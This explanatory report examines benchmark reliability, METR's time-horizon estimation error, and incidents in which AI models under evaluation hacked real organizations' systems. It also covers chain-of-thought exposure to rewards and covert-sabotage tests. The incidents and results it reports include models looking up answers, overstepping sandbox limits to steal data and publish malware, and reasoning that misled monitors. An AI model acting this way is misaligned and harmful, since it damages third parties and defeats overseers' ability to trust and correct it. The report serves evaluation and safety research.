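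Benchmarks built from old bugs are especially vulnerable to agents looking up the answers, because the fixes are public. Cursor, which makes programming tools, examined how often agents used these fixes, and Jain reports the results for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A second model read 731 records of the agent's work and judged that 63% of the successful repairs had relied on finding the known fix, usually on the web. In 9% of all the records, the agent had searched the project's version history, which contained the future fix and was included in the test environment by mistake.

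Cursor then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has an interest in the outcome because it promotes its own private benchmark, but among the models it tested, it reported the largest drop for its own.

If Opus 4.8 had needed a known fix for every repair where it relied on one, its score would have dropped to about 32% when the restrictions were applied. It dropped by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems on its own. Counting every lookup as a failure would therefore have greatly understated its ability. The three-quarters estimate is rough because the restrictions also blocked ordinary uses of the web, and Jain notes that the amount of cheating depends on the prompt.

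Lookups also exaggerated the progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in the normal setup and the older Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. With the restrictions, the scores were 82.0% and 76.1%. The gap shrank because the older model had hardly used lookups.

An inflated programming score gives false assurance when a company relies on it to let an agent repair security holes in private code, which has no published fixes. In a test of hacking ability, looking up a published solution gives a false alarm because it makes the agent seem better at hacking than it is. NIST reports that on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 found a walkthrough on the web and submitted the flag from it. NIST found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested.

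In total, cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of NIST's Cybench logs. That is far below Cursor's 63%, but NIST tested older models on a different kind of task. NIST and UK AISI both present their figures for cheating as lower bounds because automated searches miss some cases.

Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up published answers, but it can also make the test underestimate what the model could do in a real attack. Real attackers can search for documentation, tools and known weaknesses, which the model cannot do offline.

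## The regularization mistake in METR's time horizons

A benchmark result can be wrong even if the grader marks every attempt correctly, because the software that turns the marks into a single number can have errors too. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, made a mistake in this step. The mistake affected its time horizons, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, until March 2026.

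*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to compare models with people. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model usually works much faster. The paper found that leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of this growth helped build support for slowing AI development.

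### How METR calculates a horizon

The test has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Each model attempts each task several times, and grading code marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

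METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

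Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With a slope of 0.8, its 80% horizon is about 127 minutes. With a flatter slope of 0.6, it is about 71 minutes, because the model's success rate starts to fall at shorter task lengths.

The software is supposed to choose the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so the software divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

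### The penalty on steep curves

Until 3 March 2026, the code maximized a different quantity:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − *β*²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term penalizes steep slopes. This kind of penalty, called regularization, is common in machine learning because it stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. Here it pulled every slope toward zero. At a slope of zero, a model would be equally likely to succeed at a one-minute task and a ten-hour task. METR corrected the mistake by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

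The penalty flattened every model's curve, but its effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. The penalty does not contain *h*, so the software still chose *h* to make the predicted successes match the observed ones overall. As a result, the curve pivoted around a point somewhere in the middle of the data instead of shifting up or down as a whole.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the result. The strong one succeeds in 70% of attempts at four-hour tasks, and the weak one succeeds in 30% of attempts at ten-minute tasks. Each model's curve has to pass through that model's point.

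| Model | 50% horizon, *β* = 0.8 | 50% horizon, *β* = 0.6 | 80% horizon, *β* = 0.8 | 80% horizon, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11.5 hours | 16.4 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Weak | 3.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 37 seconds | 15 seconds |

The strong model's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of more than four hours, where flattening raises the curve, so its 50% horizon grows. The weak model's success rate falls to 50% at less than ten minutes, where flattening lowers the curve, so its 50% horizon shrinks. Both models' 80% horizons shrink.

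METR's estimates changed in these directions, but by less. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, had less effect on those of earlier models, and generally raised 80% horizons. Aigazine reported that the February estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The fix lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes, a drop of about 17%, and raised the model's 80% horizon from 63 minutes to about 70. With these figures, the formula for the 80% horizon gives a slope of roughly 0.53 before the fix and 0.59 after it.

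For the strongest models, the mistake overstated the length of task they could complete 50% of the time, which raised a false alarm, and understated the length they could complete 80% of the time, which gave false assurance. The 50% figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying after repeated failures, while the 80% figure matters more for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

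### Modeling choices with larger effects

The penalty was a mistake, but other parts of the calculation involve choices on which statisticians can reasonably disagree. After the correction, METR tried several alternatives to those choices and found that some changed the estimates more than the mistake had.

One issue is that a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on some easy tasks and the model succeeds at only 90% of them, those failures count heavily against the fit. Flattening the slope gives the failures a higher probability and so improves the fit, but it also moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. METR's tasks all take less than 30 hours, so there is little data at the long end to prevent this.

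To measure the effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried fits that are less sensitive to these failures. Some used curves that approach certainty more slowly, one capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and one gave all models the same slope. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The common-slope fit gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes.

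The common slope also predicted new results best. METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and compared the predictions with the results on the missing family. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar comparison on 26 models, and the common slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This is a good argument for changing the method, but the separate slopes were not a software error, since METR chose them deliberately and its code fitted them as planned once the penalty was removed.

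Some accounts confuse the effect of the regularization penalty with the effect of the curve's shape. MindStudio's *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%* attributes a 35% understatement to the regularization term and says a fixed slope pushes the published numbers up. Both the direction and the cause are wrong for recent models' 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20% and raised only the 80% horizons. Changing the curve could lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%.

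### Which tasks count and how long they take

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. METR's test includes five of them, all public. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. METR suspects that the model is good at this type of task, which involves optimizing a program or a training run. If so, both estimates are legitimate, and the gap between them shows how much a few long tasks can affect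 the result.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' guesses fall within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them. When METR counted every task over 8 hours as taking 8, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

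METR also added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to estimate the horizons without any error. This method suggested that removing the existing error would lower the standard estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60% for leading models.

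Other reasonable changes raise the estimates. METR normally ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's 80% horizons are disputed separately. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, argued that they were about ten times too high. Its reasoning was that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and at this level the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to the results on all tasks. The reanalysis's author acknowledged misdescribing METR's method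 but did not accept that it fully accounts for the variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement is about how to model difficulty and unreliable human times, so fixing the regularization penalty could not settle it.

### Time Horizon 1.1

Five weeks before the correction, METR had revised much of the test. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on, or scoring errors, faults that also affected other agent benchmarks. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

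METR also moved from Vivaria, a harness it built in 2023, to UK AISI's Inspect. To separate the effect of the new harness from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks as well. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
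| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR thinks these two models performed slightly better with Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts. The differences almost disappeared on the new tasks. Switching to the new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes in Vivaria and by 41 minutes in Inspect, a larger effect than changing the harness had.

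METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but they shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR describes progress as 20% faster, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a growth rate about 26% higher. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

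This careful comparison of two harnesses could not have revealed the penalty, because the results from both went through the same curve-fitting method and the mistake affected both sets of estimates. The same mistake affected all the horizons and doubling times in the January release.

### Conclusions that survived the correction

The original estimates of individual models' horizons were too imprecise for the correction to overturn any conclusion about a single model. Opus 4.6's corrected estimate of 12 hours lies well inside the original interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR originally estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main researchers wrote in a note for METR that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

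Such a mistake can still do harm even when the interval is wide. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. This shows how much the result depends on the sample, but it could not reveal the effect of the penalty, which was the same in every fit. People also tend to use the central estimate. For example, a rule requiring extra safeguards above a 50% horizon of 13 hours would have applied to Opus 4.6 in February but not after the correction.

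The finding that horizons grew rapidly is much more secure. In Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or about 6.5 doublings. Lowering the Opus 4.5 estimate by 20%, the largest reduction METR reported for a recent model, removes about a third of a doubling and would make the average doubling time about 5% longer. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times also had little effect, changing doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A possible bias from giving harder tasks to more skilled people remained untested. If METR did this, those people's times would make the harder tasks look too short, and the measured growth could be wrong.

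Steady doubling of the time horizon also doesn't mean that each doubling is equally difficult for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how task difficulty increases with human time, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

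### Later estimates

METR recorded the correction in the dated log on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The three later entries, up to 8 May 2026, add new models and report no further corrections. In the last, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve most of it.

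METR published new estimates for newer public models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. The regularization penalty is gone, but the uncertainty about task length has grown because most of the human times in the new test are estimates.

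## Test environments connected to the internet by mistake

METR's mistake changed a published number after the tests had finished. In 2026, Anthropic ran hacking tests that it assumed were cut off from the internet but were not. That mistake did harm while the tests were running and left evaluators unsure what the model's actions meant.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached live Hugging Face systems. Anthropic then reviewed the logs of its own hacking tests and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006 in which a model could have had internet access, where a model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. Four of the six affected the same organization, so Anthropic counted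 three incidents.

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify where it could look for the flag. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed until the review, nor did the two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then.

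In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a batch that its July review had missed. One run in that batch, from January, had also reached outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The table lists the four incidents as Anthropic described them in September. For Opus 4.7, it describes the most aggressive of the four runs.

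| Model | Runs | Other faults in the test | What the model did outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded the real company's user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
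| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | None reported | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped attacking it |

### Effects on the score

A grader that only checks for the flag would score the Mythos 5 run as a failure, just as it would score a model that had done nothing. Someone who saw only the score would not learn about the most alarming event in the test.

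A faulty environment can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model would find the flag in 40% of runs, but the target shuts down too early in a quarter of them, regardless of how well the model is doing. The measured success rate would then be 30%. Evaluators would have to rerun the test to correct this, because the missing successes never took place. Rescoring the saved replies would be enough if the error were instead a parser that missed correct answers.

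An internet connection can raise a model's score by letting it look up answers. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions to the test they were taking. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports that the agent went to an outside system because it held information related to CyberGym, the project behind the test. A score obtained this way would overstate the model's skill at the intended task, as it does when models look up fixes in coding benchmarks. But breaking out of a sealed environment is itself evidence of hacking ability, so a lower score after correcting for cheating would not mean the model is less dangerous.

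### The July explanation

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model's own tendencies lead it to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that the models' behavior was largely understandable because the prompt had told them that they were offline in a simulation. Hacking tests also often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong. The models had pursued only the assigned task, and the most recent one had stopped on its own when it recognized a real company.

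In its July report, Anthropic did criticize how far Mythos 5 had gone, and noted that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognizing that the system was real. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

Much of the argument relied on the models' chains of thought. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic took this reasoning as evidence of what the model believed.

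By 31 August, Anthropic no longer thought that operational problems were the whole explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task as faults in the models. On 9 September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment and withdrew the July explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

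### Evidence against an honest mistake

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, the evidence it saw should have made a simulation seem likely, and correcting the mistake should have changed its behavior. Anthropic tested both predictions.

For the first, it showed each piece of output from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly classified only about 1% that way, had treated 72% as part of a simulation, and had not addressed the question for the rest. The model could therefore recognize the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

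To test the second prediction, Anthropic edited the log, restarted the model from that point and recorded what it did next. Stronger signs of a real internet had a large effect on Mythos 5's reasoning when it was about to commit to publishing the software. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

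This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because the stated belief changed and the behavior did not. It does not show that the model was indifferent to real harm, because the model never published the software by the original route when Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

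The model's recent activity also seemed to make it continue. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when placed immediately before its next turn, and in 40% when placed three turns earlier.

Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions gave further reason to doubt its account. It acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told the operators would not read them. When it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Its output included signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, because the tool's explanations can be made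 up.

### The other models

The July report described the research model's decision to stop as somewhat reassuring. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This may understate how likely it was to stop eventually. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if each decision to continue made the next more likely, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

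Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system, but it almost never asked whether it had permission. Further evidence that the business was real hardly affected its behavior. In reruns with no changes, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

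The harness also contributed to the models' behavior. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, recognized that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to give up. The command failed, and the model tried seven more times over the rest of the run. When Anthropic edited the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Treating these runs as plain evidence that the models were determined to attack would exaggerate the danger. A working exit would probably have prevented both incidents, though its absence does not excuse breaking into other organizations' systems.

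All this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own products, and other Claude models did much of the grading. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages. The reruns also started in the middle of an attack, so they may measure a tendency to continue an attack already under way. The revision is more credible because it made Anthropic's models look worse, but the company also found that its newer models behave better, which it has an interest in reporting. Anthropic arranged for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks, to provide an independent check.

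### False assurance from blaming the harness

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. This is compatible with the revised diagnosis, because the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' tendencies determined how they used it. Sealing the sandbox does not fully solve the problem, because a model with the same tendencies may later work for a customer who gives it internet access on purpose.

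*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a UK AISI test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organizations. An accidental connection could not explain these actions, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time.

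The rate in Anthropic's July review, six runs out of 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500), is a poor estimate of how readily a model crosses boundaries. The total combines different models and tests, and many runs probably gave the model no reason to look outside the test environment. Judged by that rate alone, the problem would have seemed much smaller.

If Anthropic had blamed the harness, it would also have made repairs in the wrong place. When it looked for causes in the model, it re-examined a training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable and which had done only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of these exercises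 averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The model's written reasoning misled software as well as people. Anthropic tested whether an automatic monitor that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage and recklessness would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

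The Next Web's article on the September assessment, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still gave the July explanation, attributing the events to false information that the model had believed.

### Simulated tests of the same behavior

Anthropic built simulated hacking tests that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and used them to compare its models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

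Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only when they had described the environment as simulated, and this time they were right. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots. It is hard to tell from these tests whether a model attacks only targets it correctly recognizes as fake or would also persuade itself to attack real ones. It is also unclear why newer models have lower rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models improved because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. In the second case, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

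The wording of a prompt can make a run easier to interpret. A model that has been told it has no internet access may treat any website it reaches as fake. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." If the model goes online anyway, it has disobeyed an instruction, even if it treats the website as fake. Anthropic also asks testers to check the environment before each evaluation.

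### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description.

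Anthropic responded by suspending live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders from the tests, but the company must now study how its models treat real websites mostly through simulations, which the models may recognize.

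## Model reasoning shown to the reward signal by mistake

In the Mythos 5 attack, the model's written reasoning misled a monitor by describing real systems as simulated. A training error that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 may have encouraged some of its models to leave things out of their reasoning, which can also mislead.

Developers monitor the chain of thought because a plan to cheat may appear there before it shows in the model's actions. In one experiment, OpenAI gave an agent partly finished code and told it to make all the tests pass. A second model monitored the agent's reasoning, actions and final output, and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring alongside safety training, behavioral testing and code review.

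Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model has no incentive to hide its plans. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt at a task. If the scorer sees only the result, a model that cheats successfully gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning mentions the cheating. If the scorer also reads the reasoning and deducts points for admitting to cheating, the best strategy is to cheat without mentioning it, and training can remove the admission without stopping the cheating.

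Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and admits it in its reasoning 80% of the time. A monitor that catches every admission and nothing else reports a cheating rate of 8%. After training that penalizes admissions, the model still cheats on 10% of tasks but admits it only 20% of the time, so the monitor reports 2%. In the formula for marking errors, *m* has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. A developer who corrected the new figure using the *m* measured before training would get 2.5% and conclude that cheating had fallen by three quarters.

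For this reason, developers try to hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing the model's tests, to clarify that the company still avoided training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

### The errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

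Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller error. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that the reward signal had taken the reasoning into account in less than 0.01% of episodes. These came disproportionately from the later parts of training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Such episodes could have had more effect than their number suggests, because reasoning about a harmful request is more likely than reasoning about a harmless one to contain something a grader would penalize.

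The Opus 4.6 card did not mention the larger error, so readers would have taken 0.01% as the upper limit for the whole training run. Anthropic's later report gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview and no separate figure for the two older models. If the share was similar for Opus 4.6, the true exposure was at least 800 times the limit in the card.

The error also affected the next public model, Claude Opus 4.7. Zvi's commentary on its system card, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reports that the error exposed the model's reasoning in 7.8% of episodes. Zvi had expected this because the model came out so soon after Mythos Preview. The commentary also lists version 4.5 among the affected models, but Anthropic's April report does not.

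In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought), the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research criticized the company for letting this happen more than once. Redwood argued that after finding the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process so that the reasoning could not reach the reward signal again. It also pointed to the earlier Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning had been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid this. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies hand more development work to AI systems, and more dangerous as models become more capable.

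### Whether the reasoning affected the rewards

One reader of Redwood's criticism replied that the exposure had probably had no effect. A program could check the results of the affected tasks, so the reasoning should have been irrelevant to the reward. For example, if the task is to change a setting on a computer, the reward code can look up the setting and ignore any other text. Changing the reasoning would then not increase the model's reward.

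This argument is good when the reward code only checks a result, but Anthropic reports that the reasoning also reached preference models in some cases. A preference model predicts which of several replies people would prefer, and nothing guarantees that it will ignore the reasoning. Redwood also answered that a grader's instructions would naturally include general standards of good behavior, and that even a grader asked only about task completion might mark a model down for saying it meant to cheat.

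Anthropic accepts that the error would have put some training pressure on the reasoning, but does not know whether the effect was significant. The reasoning could have influenced the reward in 8% of episodes, but the share in which it did is unknown and could be much smaller.

### Tests of hidden side tasks

If the training did teach models to leave things out of their reasoning, the effect might show up in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. An agent gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and has to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of runs, significantly more often than earlier models.

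Opus 4.6 outperformed Opus 4.5 at undetected sabotage only when it reasoned in text that the monitor could read. With written reasoning switched off, it succeeded undetected in 16% of runs, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. When both models could reason in a space hidden from the monitor, they did about equally well. Opus 4.6 apparently gave itself away less often but was no better at sabotage in general.

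Training against the reasoning could produce this pattern, but the system card suggests two other possible causes. Opus 4.6 had first learned to reason by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models. It also sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its replies to users. Training does score those replies, so habits learned there could carry over to the private reasoning. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of the model in the same way but with the reasoning hidden from the reward code.

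Results for Mythos Preview are also hard to interpret. On SHADE-Arena, its rate of undetected success with long reasoning was about 3.8%, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable improvement in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. But the same error affected Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the error's effect. (These figures are not comparable with the 18% above, since Zvi quotes a later Anthropic comparison in which Opus 4.6 scored no more than 1.5%.)

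Other tests did not show a clear improvement. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test that also involves a secret side task, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below Opus 4.6 depending on the setting. In a third test, an investigator model tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation, and Mythos Preview kept it secret less reliably than Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview may be better than Opus 4.6 at hiding a side task from a monitor, but that the ability is still weak.

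Anthropic also checked whether its models hide information in the wording of their reasoning, for instance by using bulleted lists for one meaning and numbered lists for another. For Opus 4.6, it fine-tuned one copy of the base model on original reasoning and another on paraphrases. Paraphrasing would have erased most such codes, yet the two copies performed very similarly on competition mathematics. A similar test of Mythos Preview gave the same result. These results are good evidence against a hidden code in mathematical reasoning, but weak evidence about omissions, because a paraphrase can't restore something the model never wrote.

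Redwood Research suspects that Claude models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that the accidental exposure is the main reason. It thinks the effect of training on scored replies, which carries over to the reasoning, matters more. If that is right, fixing the reward code will not make the reasoning fully informative.

### How much Anthropic relied on the reasoning

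Anthropic's safety case mostly didn't depend on reading the model's reasoning, as Redwood Research acknowledged, so the error damaged the case less than it otherwise would have. Redwood therefore did not consider the incidents typical of how carefully Anthropic does its safety work, and thought the company tried harder with the parts that mattered more to its argument.

Anthropic wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. In its report, it claimed only that if a subject does not appear legibly in the reasoning, the model is probably not thinking about it in many successive steps. A model needs the written text to pass intermediate results from one step to the next, so a complicated secret plan should be hard to carry out without leaving traces. A simple plan, such as deliberately doing slightly worse on a task, might not need written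 steps.

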